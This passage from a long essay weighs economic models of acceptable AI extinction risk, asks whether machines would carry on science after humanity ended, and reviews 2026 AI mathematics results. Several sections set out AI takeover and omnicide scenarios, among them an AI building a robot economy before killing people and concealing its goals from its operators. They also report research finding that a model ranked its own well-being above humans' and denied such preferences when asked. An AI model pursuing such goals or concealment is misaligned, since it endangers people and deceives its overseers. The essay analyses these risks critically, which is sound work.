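Running the AI for one more year costs *d* × *v* in expected loss of life and brings growth of *g*, both as shares of a year's consumption. If *d* is 1%, *g* is 10% and *v* is 6, the cost is 6% and the gain is 10%, so the planner should go ahead. But *v* rises as people get richer, because their lives are better and an extra dollar matters less to them. Suppose that well-being grows with the logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling adds the same amount. Then *v* rises by *g* for every year that the AI runs, and the planner should stop when

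*d* × (*v* + *gT*) = *g*

which gives

*T* = 1/*d* − *v*/*g*

With the same numbers, *T* is 100 − 60 = 40 years. Consumption ends up 55 times as high as today, and the chance of extinction along the way is 1 − *e*^(−0.4), or 33%. Jones reports the same figures.

If the yearly danger is 2% instead of 1%, the formula gives minus ten years, so the planner should never start. The planner should start only if the danger is below *g*/*v*, about 1.7% a year. A planner who is unsure whether the danger is 1% or 2% therefore can't tell whether to take a one-in-three gamble or none. Jones says that both values are made up only to illustrate the trade-off.

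### Diminishing returns to consumption

The logarithm may exaggerate how much people gain from becoming very rich. Economists measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value by a number called the curvature, which is 1 for the logarithm and higher if the value falls faster. With a curvature of 2, well-being in a year is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption relative to today's. It is 6 now and can never reach 7, so even unlimited wealth would make a year of life at most a sixth better.

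The value of a year of life is now 7*c* − 1, which rises much faster than before. The planner still stops when it reaches *g*/*d*, or 10:

7*c* − 1 = 10, so *c* = 11/7 = 1.57

At 10% growth, consumption takes 4.5 years to rise by 57%, and the chance of extinction over that time is 4.4%. This also matches Jones's rounded figure of 4%. With a curvature of 3, the planner runs the AI for 2.4 years and accepts a 2% risk.

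The same formula shows why rich and poor people might disagree about AI. With a curvature of 2 and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, someone who consumes half the American average would want to run the AI for about 11 years, at a total risk of 11%, while someone who consumes twice the average wouldn't want to run it at all. The model doesn't include redistribution from rich to poor, which could also make poor people better off without endangering anyone.

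### Why longer lives change the answer

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly danger with a one-off transition risk. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people have a 1% chance of dying each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes unlimited. AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy to 200.

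| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

*Highest transition risk at which the planner in Jones's second model launches AI.*

If the curvature is 1, unlimited consumption is worth any risk short of certain death, because utility is then logarithmic and has no upper limit. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes a higher curvature. With a curvature of 2, unlimited consumption is worth a risk of only 7.1%. The acceptable risk would be 14% if the alternative were staying at today's standard of living permanently, but ordinary growth would bring people half of the gain anyway.

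Longer life raises the acceptable risk much more than faster growth does because it isn't subject to the same diminishing returns. A second century of life may be as good as the first. In Jones's formula, a planner with a curvature of 2 would accept a risk of about 26% to halve the death rate, even without faster growth. Bostrom's timing model also yields high acceptable risks, which depend on the same effect.

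If AI brings only wealth, a planner who cares more about the distant future accepts less extinction risk. When Jones makes the planner more patient, the acceptable risk for unlimited consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, making the planner more patient raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. Births continue at the same rate in this model, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and a patient planner counts all the extra lives. Jones shows that the result doesn't depend entirely on endless population growth. If the same number of people were born every year and each lived twice as long, the total amount of life would double, and a planner who didn't discount the future at all would accept a risk of up to 50%.

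This is hard to reconcile with the longtermist case for caution, but the model assumes that without AI the death rate would stay at 1% forever. If ordinary medical research could halve that rate within two centuries, a very patient planner could get most of the benefit without the risk. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI while safety research lowers the danger. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an extension of the model written for effective altruists, lets the planner pause before launching AI. Correcting an error in its code in August 2025 showed that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

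### A planner who accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a far more cautious conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They break p(doom), slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, into four steps: AI becomes able to do all valuable work better than people, it takes over the most important decisions, and its goals either conflict with human welfare from the start or come to do so later because nobody can correct them. If each step has a 50% chance, p(doom) is about 19%.

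Delay matters in this model because an AI might serve people well for decades before killing them. For example, it might discover a technology that lets it do without something people need, such as breathable air. Rapid growth might also cause harm that builds up slowly, or people might come to depend on an AI that then stops working.

In their main case, economic growth rises from 1.75% a year to 30%, and the planner discounts the future at 3% a year. The results depend on the curvature of the utility function, and they think 1.5 is the most realistic value.

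| Curvature | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty | After 20 years |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 45% | After 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | After 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | After 379 years |

*Results from Growiec and Prettner for 30% growth and a 3% discount rate.*

In the last column, the planner is willing to let everyone die as long as it happens late enough, because at a discount rate of 3%, everything after the 196th year counts for only 0.28% of the future. That is also the largest immediate risk the planner would take. If the danger instead kept growing with consumption, a planner with a curvature of 1.5 would never want AI to take over.

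A limit of 0.28% is far below the 4.9% that Jones finds with an even higher curvature. Much of the difference comes from how much better life can still become in each model. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the subsistence level, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level, a number close to American consumption per person in dollars. At a curvature of 1.5, people would then already have 99.5% of the highest possible well-being, and a year of life would be worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model. AI could add almost nothing to well-being, so almost no risk would be worth taking. If people started at 16 times subsistence, which would give Jones's ratio, the same formula would allow a risk of about 16%.

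The very low limit is therefore not a good guide to what people would accept. Growiec and Prettner advise caution with their results, partly because a single number in the model sets both how people spread consumption over time and how they feel about extinction. Nobody knows whether those two attitudes are related.

### Paying to make AI safer

So far the planner could only accept AI with its dangers or reject it. Growiec and Prettner also ask how much consumption people would give up to remove the danger. Even with logarithmic well-being, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because, at 30% annual growth, consumption rises eightfold in about seven years. People who gave up seven eighths of it would therefore always be about seven years behind where they could have been.

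Jones asks a more practical question in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), where he now assumes that companies will build AI anyway. In a Stanford article, Gilson (2026) describes the two disasters that worry Jones: the wrong people could get a weapon such as an AI-designed virus, or an AI could wipe people out as a superintelligent alien might, perhaps without malice.

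Jones starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's national income, mostly by staying at home, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those it threatened. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's national income per person in the United States. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. At a risk of 5% to 10%, the planner with a curvature of 2 would refuse AI that brought only faster growth, but would launch AI that also halved the death rate.

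How much to spend on safety depends on whether the spending would reduce the risk. In Jones's main case, people face a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now, and safety work could remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's national income would lower the risk to 0.75%. Jones finds that people should spend 15.8% of national income every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. This result gives no weight to future generations. If people also cared about one future generation as large as the present population, they should spend 29.5%.

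Nobody knows how well safety spending works, so Jones ran the model ten million times with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of national income. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money could hardly reduce it. The published version concludes that spending at least 1% of national income a year makes sense in most cases. For the United States, that would be roughly $270 billion. Growiec and Prettner quote an estimate that spending to reduce catastrophic AI risk was about $50 million in 2020.

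People don't have to be longtermists to accept this argument. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, point out that longtermism would justify preventing catastrophes even if that placed extreme burdens on people alive now, so democratic governments can't base their policy on it. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to show that governments should spend much more on prevention.

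### When science itself creates the danger

AI companies do much of their research outside universities, so a government could speed up or slow down ordinary science without much effect on AI. But ordinary science has its own dangers. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) asks whether faster science is still worthwhile if it also helps terrorists design viruses deadlier than any in nature. He wrote the report as a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, which funds scientific research.

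Clancy compares the world as it is with one in which all science stops for a year and then resumes. The pause deprives people of a year of discoveries, but it also delays by a year what he calls the "time of perils", a period in which small groups can engineer such viruses. Thorstad and the longtermists he criticizes use the phrase for dangers of every kind, but Clancy uses it only for biological ones.

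The danger would arrive well before most of the benefits. Clancy assumes that the time of perils starts in about 15 years and that an engineered virus would spread worldwide within months. A scientific discovery takes about 20 years to become a useful technology in rich countries and another 54 to reach the average person in the world. He estimates that a year of science eventually raises everyone's income by 0.25% and accounts for a little over half of a year's normal gain in life expectancy.

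Clancy's simplest calculation concerns a parent who can stop science for a year. If science continues, the parent's child spends one more year in the time of perils. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so two lives are at stake. Higher income would make the grandchild's life about 0.13% better and better health would add 0.26%, for a total of 0.39%. The parent should so let science continue if the extra danger is below half of that, or about 0.2% a year. In his fuller models, the limit is 0.13% to 0.15%.

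He estimates the danger using a tournament in which forecasters debated threats to humanity and revised their forecasts. Some were superforecasters, who had predicted near-term events well, and others were specialists, including 14 in biosecurity.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of death per person, per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Extra chance of extinction per year | 0.00016% | 0.023% |
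| Value of the future at which a pause becomes better | 19,000 to 91,000 years | 95 to 472 years |

*Clancy's estimates from the tournament for the time of perils. The last row measures the value of the future beyond the present era in years of today's total human welfare.*

Science is clearly worthwhile if we leave extinction aside. Even the specialists' figure is less than a third of the limit, although it is equivalent to repeating Covid-19's 2021 death toll every two and a half years. Using that figure reduces the value of science by about 30% in one version of the model.

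Including extinction risk can reverse this conclusion. Under the specialists' estimates, a year without science would be better if the future is worth more than a few centuries of life as it is now; under the superforecasters' estimates, the threshold is tens of thousands of years. Clancy thinks the superforecasters have a three in four chance of being closer to the truth. In the tournament, participants who best predicted others' answers also gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Those most worried about AI were also much more worried about asteroids and volcanoes, which suggests general pessimism more than special knowledge.

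Even if the specialists are right, he thinks there is a 50% chance that scientists have already made the dangerous discoveries, in which case a pause would come too late. He sees the same chance that faster science would reduce the total danger by bringing defences sooner. That leaves about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction. He concludes that governments should speed up science and separately fund work on its dangers.

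As Clancy recognizes, the 6% still matters because the loss in those cases could be enormous. If one multiplies the specialists' extinction risk by 6% and ignores the cases in which faster science makes people safer, a pause is still better for anyone who thinks the future is worth more than roughly 2,000 to 10,000 years of present welfare. Most longtermists think it is worth far more. They might still prefer faster science if they expected it to bring defences, so the choice depends heavily on whether it would, and Clancy can offer only even odds on that.

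### What the models leave out

In all these models, science is good only because it makes people richer or helps them live longer. Someone who values knowledge for itself would see a larger benefit from AI, though perhaps not much larger. If knowing the answers to humanity's greatest questions made every year of life 2% better, roughly as Aaronson's Faust parameter implies, the acceptable risk in Jones's second model with 10% growth and a curvature of 2 would rise from 4.9% to 6.7%. The models also treat extinction as the end of everything valuable, so any discoveries that machines might make afterwards count for nothing.

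The models differ in how much weight they give people not yet born. Jones leaves them out of his main estimates of safety spending. His earlier models include them, but in the simplest one the number of people makes no difference, because it multiplies the gains and the losses equally. Growiec and Prettner include future people but discount them. At 3% a year, a person living 200 years from now counts about 1/400 as much as someone alive today. Clancy discounts the future by 2% a year because he thinks forecasts become unreliable, not because he thinks later people matter less.

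None of the models accounts for whether people consent to the risk. The planner decides for everybody, using a value of life based on American policy, and treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people would disagree with this equivalence and that their view could justify lower limits on acceptable risk. No such planner exists in practice, and Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to decide instead. They think these people's careers suggest an unusually low fear of extinction.

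## Whether AI would continue science, and whether that would matter without people

Successionists give some value to what machines might discover after human extinction, which the economists' models do not, and they mostly assume that the discoveries would continue. Whether they would depends on what AI can do without human help and what goals it would have. Even if AI continued doing science, its research might be worth little if no machine was conscious of the results.

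### How much AI needed people in 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers by a single unreleased AI model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company tried the model on about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, which asked for a full solution even if the problem was still open. Most attempts evidently produced nothing worth publishing. The successful ones took an average of three hours' computing and covered 90 of the 500 most important open problems on one list.

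The papers included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how well computers can approximate answers that they can't find exactly. For example, a computer can quickly split a network into two groups with at least about 87.8% of the maximum possible number of links between them. The proof means that no fast method can guarantee a higher percentage unless there are also fast methods for thousands of other problems that experts believe to be hard. People chose the problem and decided to publish the answer, but the model seems to have found the proof alone. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years, and her husband, Aaronson, reported that she found a completely new construction in this one.

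Work on the Riemann hypothesis took more human guidance. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the points where it equals zero) determine how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all the zeros that matter for this lie on a single line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how an employee who was not a mathematician asked the company's model, Claude, to "take a real stab" at the problem. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. The employee told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are copies of the model working on parts of the task. Two of them developed the main ideas, 30 looked for new ideas and failed, and 13 checked the arguments. The employee mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going". Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it proved that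 at least 67.2% of the zeros are on the line, up from 41.6%.

In November, Claude worked with an expert, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a letter in which Alpöge says he found a way to combine two ideas in a simplified version of the problem and guided Claude to the matching situation in the real one, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. They wrote the proof in 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organizations behind Lean and its main mathematical library certified the next day that the statement and the proof were correct. Alpöge's guidance may explain why this attempt succeeded and the one in August didn't, but the model may also have improved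 since then.

In all these cases, people supplied the question. Without people, machines would have to decide which questions were worth asking, and that can be the hardest part of research. The mathematician David Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, recalls that the hard part of one of his best theorems was sensing that something like it ought to be true and finding the right definitions, after which the proof was easy. Mowshowitz wrote in October that nobody could yet show that AI was better than people at proposing conjectures, though he didn't expect that to last.

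It is also unclear how inventive the proofs are. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says that OpenAI's proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis relies heavily on ideas that people had already toyed with but had lacked the courage or foresight to combine. The proof of the full hypothesis struck him at first glance as completely different.

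Success in mathematics doesn't show that AI could do the rest of science. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything that people can test definitively, including the design of better AI. But Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the skill won't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. Medicine and materials science have nothing like Lean, so a machine that proposed a new drug would have to make and test it. Machines that survived us could probably continue mathematics for as long as their computers ran, but they would also have to run laboratories to continue biology.

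### Whether knowledge improves goals

An AI that could do science might not want to. According to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. A mind far more capable than Einstein's could devote itself to making paperclips. It might master moral philosophy to deceive people, without ever using that knowledge to question its goal.

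Aaronson accepts that such a mind is possible but doubts that it would arise easily. He proposes the weaker "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", on which a mind can have intelligence without good goals, but usually only if something causes the two to separate. For example, some brilliant people now care mostly about heroin, but something other than reading made them that way. He thinks education has generally improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, and he credits it with widening our sympathies and helping to abolish slavery. He argues that anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis in practice can't regard knowledge as a means of moral improvement.

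That last step is doubtful. Education could improve people because they already have traits it can build on, such as sympathy for others and a wish to think well of themselves, and it might do nothing for a mind without them. One of Aaronson's readers noted that evolution gave us our drives, whereas engineers will choose an AI's. Another compared AI to a person who has learned moral rules as facts without taking them to heart. Aaronson would presumably reply that today's AI systems learn from human writing and don't single-mindedly pursue one goal, so they may be more like us than the paperclip maker is.

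If Aaronson is right, an AI that learned a great deal would probably come to care about people, so we would have less reason to fear that it would kill them. But his view offers little reassurance about what an AI would do after killing everyone. Its knowledge would have failed to improve its goals in the most important respect, so we could hardly count on that knowledge to have made it love truth.

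### Research as a means to something else

Even an AI with no interest in truth would need to do some science. The paperclip maker would need to know about metallurgy, energy, space travel and anything that might destroy it. But it would stop when further research would reduce the total number of paperclips. If a project used 1% of its resources, the results would have to raise production by slightly more than 1%. A better engine might do that, but a study of how birdsong evolved almost certainly wouldn't.

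How much science this would lead to depends on the AI's goal. An AI whose goal was to fill the galaxy with paperclips might study physics for millions of years, and perhaps get further towards Knutzen's comprehension of nature than people ever would. An AI whose only goal was to keep one computer running might learn how to protect it from asteroids and then stop doing research.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave the example of an AI whose scientific goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis. As Understanding AI recounts, it converts the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged to do as much computing as possible. Everyone dies, including the people who wanted the answer, because their bodies contain useful atoms. Once this AI had its answer, it would have no reason to investigate anything else.

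Claude and Alpöge solved the problem using one company's computers, about six weeks after OpenAI released its weaker result, so the proof didn't require the resources of a solar system. But Bostrom's example concerns an AI with a single goal and enough power to take whatever would help, and wasn't a prediction of how difficult the proof would be. Claude, by contrast, was working on an assigned task, and Alpöge could have stopped at any time. The proof therefore shows that an AI can settle the hypothesis without harming anyone, which is consistent with Bostrom's example. It doesn't show what a much more powerful AI would do if proving the hypothesis were its only goal.

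Such an AI might not stop even once it had the answer. Bostrom points out in the same book that an AI told to make a fixed number of paperclips could keep using resources to check its count, since it could never be entirely certain. People were content when several independent programs had checked the Riemann proof for a day, but a single-minded AI might run a trillion more checks.

### An AI that is curious about everything

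Elon Musk has proposed giving AI a more general interest in truth. When he launched his company xAI in July 2023, he said that a "maximally curious" AI, one trying to understand the universe, would want humanity to survive because people are more interesting than an empty planet. He thought this would be safer than programming morality into an AI, since people would disagree about whose morality to use.

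Scott Alexander replied that month on his blog, in *Contra the xAI Alignment Plan*. He granted that people are more interesting than bare rock, but argued that this doesn't make a free and happy humanity the most interesting thing an AI could do with the Earth. He also pointed out that being curious about something doesn't mean treating it well. Scientists are very curious about fruit flies, and their research usually harms the flies.

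Alexander's reply seems decisive if curiosity is the AI's only motive. Such an AI might keep a few thousand people for study, or record everyone's brain in detail and then have no further use for the people themselves. It might find wars more informative than peace. Musk could say that living people will always produce something new, and that destroying an irreplaceable source of information would be foolish. That is a reason to keep some people alive, but not all eight billion, and it gives the AI no reason to care how they live. If anyone knew how to build a curious AI, it would therefore be much better for science than for existing people.

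### What language models say they prefer

Researchers have tried to measure what present AI systems value. Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave language models pairs of outcomes and made them choose the better one. They used about 500 outcomes in all. They repeated the questions, because a model doesn't always give the same answer, and then looked for a set of values that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome has an average value *μ* and a spread *σ*, and the chance that the AI prefers outcome A to outcome B is

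*Φ*[(*μ*_A − *μ*_B) / √(*σ*_A² + *σ*_B²)]

where *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution. If A is worth exactly as much as B, the chance is 50%, and it rises towards 100% as the gap between them grows.

This model fitted larger systems better than smaller ones, which suggests that preferences become more consistent as AI becomes more capable. The researchers then varied the number of people or things in an outcome to work out exchange rates between them. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, one life in Japan was worth about as much as ten in the United States. The system also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. AI systems usually deny having such preferences when asked directly.

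These findings are alarming if they describe real values, but forced choices can make a model appear to have preferences it doesn't have. Someone who considers two lives equally valuable still has to pick one, and a slight habit of picking the first option, or the less familiar country, can look like a moral view. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that models' answers to questions about values change a great deal with the format. When the researchers allowed a neutral answer, much of the apparent preference for some nationalities' lives disappeared.

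The exchange rates also provide little information about science, because the ones that Mazeika and colleagues emphasize compare people with other people and with AIs, not with discoveries. Someone could use the same method to ask how many lives a model would give up for a theory of quantum gravity, and include a neutral answer, which would produce something like a Faust parameter for the model. But GPT-4o is well behind today's systems, and a system's questionnaire answers may be a poor guide to what it would do if it controlled laboratories and power stations.

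### Discoveries that no one is aware of

Suppose an AI with no conscious experience continued doing physics for a million years after everyone had died. It developed a complete theory of the physical forces and could use it to predict anything. Whether this would have any value depends on why knowledge is good.

The mathematician Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind gives one argument that mathematical discoveries could matter even if people don't understand them. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". He says that if mathematics is valuable partly because it discovers truths, whether or not we can understand them, people inclined towards Platonism should welcome AI's ability to find more. Platonism is the view that numbers and other mathematical objects exist independently of us.

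If mathematical truths exist independently of us, a universe with no minds would contain all the same truths. The Riemann hypothesis, if true, was already true in 1859. A million years of research therefore wouldn't add any mathematical truths. The value it adds must come from the truths being discovered, so it matters what kind of thing discovers them.

A better argument starts from Nozick's experience machine. If people refuse to plug in because their beliefs would no longer match the world, that match may be what makes knowledge valuable, and an unconscious AI could have it. We also say that a geologist knows the age of the Earth while she is fast asleep, so knowing something doesn't seem to require being conscious at the time.

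However, the experience machine shows only that feelings aren't enough to make knowledge valuable. They could still be necessary. The sleeping geologist will wake up, but if she were in a permanent coma, it would be odd to take comfort in everything she still knew about rocks. An encyclopedia is also full of accurate statements, yet nobody thinks that it knows anything or that printing a second copy for an empty planet would improve the universe. Unlike an encyclopedia, an unconscious AI could use its information, but it is hard to see why that would matter if nobody benefited.

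Philosophers had a similar dispute about beauty more than a century ago. Sidgwick thought it would be irrational to produce beauty that nobody could ever contemplate. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore asked readers to imagine two worlds that no one would ever see, one of mountains, rivers and sunsets and the other a heap of filth. He thought it was better for the beautiful world to exist, but within ten years he came to believe that nothing is good in itself unless it involves consciousness. W. D. Ross, who regarded knowledge as one of the basic goods, agreed that a universe without minds would contain nothing good in itself.

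Someone who shares Moore's original intuition could extend it to knowledge and say that a universe is better if it contains an accurate account of itself. I doubt many people would give up much for this, and like the pattern of lights that nobody sees, such an account lacks what usually makes a discovery worth having. An archive might also be useful to conscious beings who evolved later or arrived from elsewhere, if they could read it. Otherwise, the case for science after human extinction depends largely on whether the machines would be conscious, which nobody knows how to establish.

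### A proof that nobody understands

Consciousness may not be enough either. Mathematicians faced a related question in 2026, when AI began to produce correct proofs faster than people could understand them. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, a top honour in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration posted by Terence Tao (2026). They argued that solving famous problems had only ever been a "tool and proxy" for understanding. Someone who solved one had usually found a new idea, which others then discussed and simplified until students could learn it from a textbook. AI companies that pursue solutions for their own sake may not produce such ideas.

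The Riemann proof soon provided an example. People used to be able to check a proof only by following its reasoning, so a proof also had to explain. Lean can check a proof that nobody has followed. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge admitted that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". Almost every mathematician already believed the hypothesis, so learning that it was true told them little. "We really wanted to know why it was true," said the Oxford mathematician James Maynard. He was thrilled by the proof but found it "slightly unsatisfying", as International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.

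A mathematician could carefully study a readable paper and still not know why the certified proof works, because the two may not match. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, didn't match the paper that came with it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) says Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem. OpenAI suggested that its models might have found two different proofs.

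Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand, but Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge. Calegari compared him to someone who finds the right book in a library that contains every possible book. The finder hasn't written it in the usual sense, but people can now start reading it. Nguyen thinks incomplete understanding isn't new in mathematics, since mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested, and some human proofs are too long for any one person to absorb. M. Levent Doğan, who responded to the declaration with Nguyen, agrees that understanding is the purpose of mathematics but says that universities have spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they publish. He thinks it would be strange to blame machines for becoming good at the same thing.

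All of them assume there will be people to do the reading. If everyone had died in December 2026, the 17 million lines would still have been correct, but nobody would have found out why the hypothesis is true. The Fields medallist Peter Scholze, quoted in the blog post *End of Civilization News*, holds that the aim of mathematical research is human understanding. If he is right, machines could prove theorems forever after our extinction without achieving that aim. Benjamin Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, similarly calls human understanding the product of mathematical work and theorems its residue.

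It would be a mistake to read too much into the word "human" here, because these mathematicians were defending a profession and its students against companies and had no reason to consider whether a machine's understanding could be just as good. Bill Thurston, a Fields medallist whom Bessis quotes, said that mathematics exists only in "a living community of mathematicians" who spread understanding and breathe life into ideas. In August, Claude's subagents did some of what such a community does when they refereed one another's work and looked for counterexamples. If machines could also find the simple idea behind a long proof, teach it to other machines and be conscious of grasping it, most of what Thurston valued might survive without us.

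If AI continued science without people, people would still have lost the chance to make discoveries themselves. In *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, a young mathematician, Kirwin Hampshire, describes discovery as a way people have encountered the divine, and fears that AI will take it away even if mathematicians can still learn and admire the results. Living people may lose this chance too if AI answers every question first, even if they keep science and all its benefits. Aaronson, in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, wonders whether mathematicians will be left at most with choosing the questions and understanding the answers. That could be enough for someone who values knowledge, but someone who values the search would regret the loss.

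## If people are destroyed before self-sustaining AI exists

An AI can't prove theorems after our deaths unless something keeps its computers running, and in 2026 people still did that work. If a pandemic had killed everyone that year, the power stations would soon have failed and research would have stopped, however good AI was at mathematics. If the same pandemic struck once robots could run power stations and chip factories, everyone would still die, but machines might continue doing science. People who value science for its own sake, or who hope for AI successors, will probably think the earlier disaster worse.

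### How everyone could die first

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could help kill all or almost all people by who intended the killing: a state, another institution such as a company, a small group of individuals, an AI, or nobody. It includes a story for each case. In the story where nobody intends the killing, robots take over nearly all work and politics, solar panels replace farms because they are more profitable, and people starve. In the story where an AI intends it, the AI first builds a robot economy that doesn't need people and only then destroys them.

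In both of these stories, machines could keep working after the deaths. The same is probably true of the stories about states and companies, which involve automated mines and factories. Only the story about individuals includes no such industry. So judging whether science would survive requires knowing when the deaths happen as well as who intended them. There are three main ways everyone could die while machines still depended on people: a war or pandemic in which AI played no part, the misuse of limited AI, or an AI killing its own operators.

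Without AI, nature is unlikely to kill everyone soon. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, point out that it hasn't done so in the past 100 centuries. If something has never happened in *n* trials, a standard estimate of its chance in the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2), which gives about 1% for the next century. If we count all of the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed, this falls to about 0.05%. But we can't infer much from this record about dangers that people have only recently created. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, found that nuclear war was unlikely to cause extinction and that pandemics were a bigger threat. A RAND scientist writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that nuclear war and pandemics are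 more tangible concerns than AI.

Limited AI could make such disasters more likely long before it could run a power station. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about individuals, people who want humanity dead rehearse an attack in simulated worlds. A plan with many steps would normally fail at some step, but with enough practice they fix the problems in advance. The AI in this story doesn't need goals of its own or the ability to survive without people.

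An AI might also kill the people who keep it running. The research group AI Impacts argues that this would destroy the AI too. The chips it runs on last about five to seven years, and much of the knowledge needed to replace them is known only to specialist engineers in several countries. Before killing them, an AI that wanted to survive would have to test whether it could replace the chips alone, and people would notice it practising chip-making more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. It could instead try to persuade or force the engineers to keep working, but it would need to control a great many people at once.

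One reader complained that this argument overlooks partial solutions that a determined AI would think of. Even if the argument is right, it applies only to an AI that plans for the long term and judges its own abilities correctly. AI Impacts accepts that an AI without long-term goals might not care about dooming itself, though it would also have less reason to seize power. An overconfident AI might start a war it couldn't survive. If farms, hospitals and water supplies all relied on the same faulty system, it could kill a great many people without any plan.

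### Whether something boring could kill everyone

Aaronson wrote in 2023 that we can confidently rule out all organic life being "annihilated by something boring". He argued that AI will be much like any other technology if it always stays roughly like the chatbots of that time. In his view, AI must become very impressive before it is powerful enough to destroy the world, so people will have had a chance to use its abilities well, even if they waste that chance.

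Critch and Krueger think that AI could cause human extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence. They are concerned with what they call "prepotent" AI, which would change the Earth at least as much as people have and which nobody could stop, even if everyone agreed to try. An AI might become prepotent by outdoing all human scientists, or just by copying itself and using up resources too fast for people to respond. They compare it to a virus, which can kill a large animal just by getting past its immune system, without being more intelligent than the animal in any ordinary sense. The comparison fits especially well for an AI that still depends on people, since a virus that kills its last host dies out too.

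They add that people can live only within narrow limits of temperature, air pressure, radiation and oxygen, whereas machines already work under the sea and on Mars. Almost any large, uncontrolled change to the planet could therefore kill us. This makes it easier to see how an AI could kill everyone without meaning to. But an AI that still needed our power stations would probably stop working before it could change the whole atmosphere.

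Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also argue that AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent. A specialized system can do great harm if many institutions rely on it or it controls something important, and copies of one model can all make the same mistake at once. But they do not claim that present AI could cause extinction. Anyone who does must explain how the failure would start and spread, why nobody would stop it, and why nobody would survive.

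Aaronson's claim is safer than it sounds because it concerns all organic life. A disease that killed every person would leave bacteria, plants and most animals alone. It could also be boring, requiring no marvellous invention first. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, so any AI catastrophe from now on will follow at least some remarkable discoveries. That is little comfort to someone who values knowledge, since we would have had the answers for only a few years.

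### What AI would need to run without people

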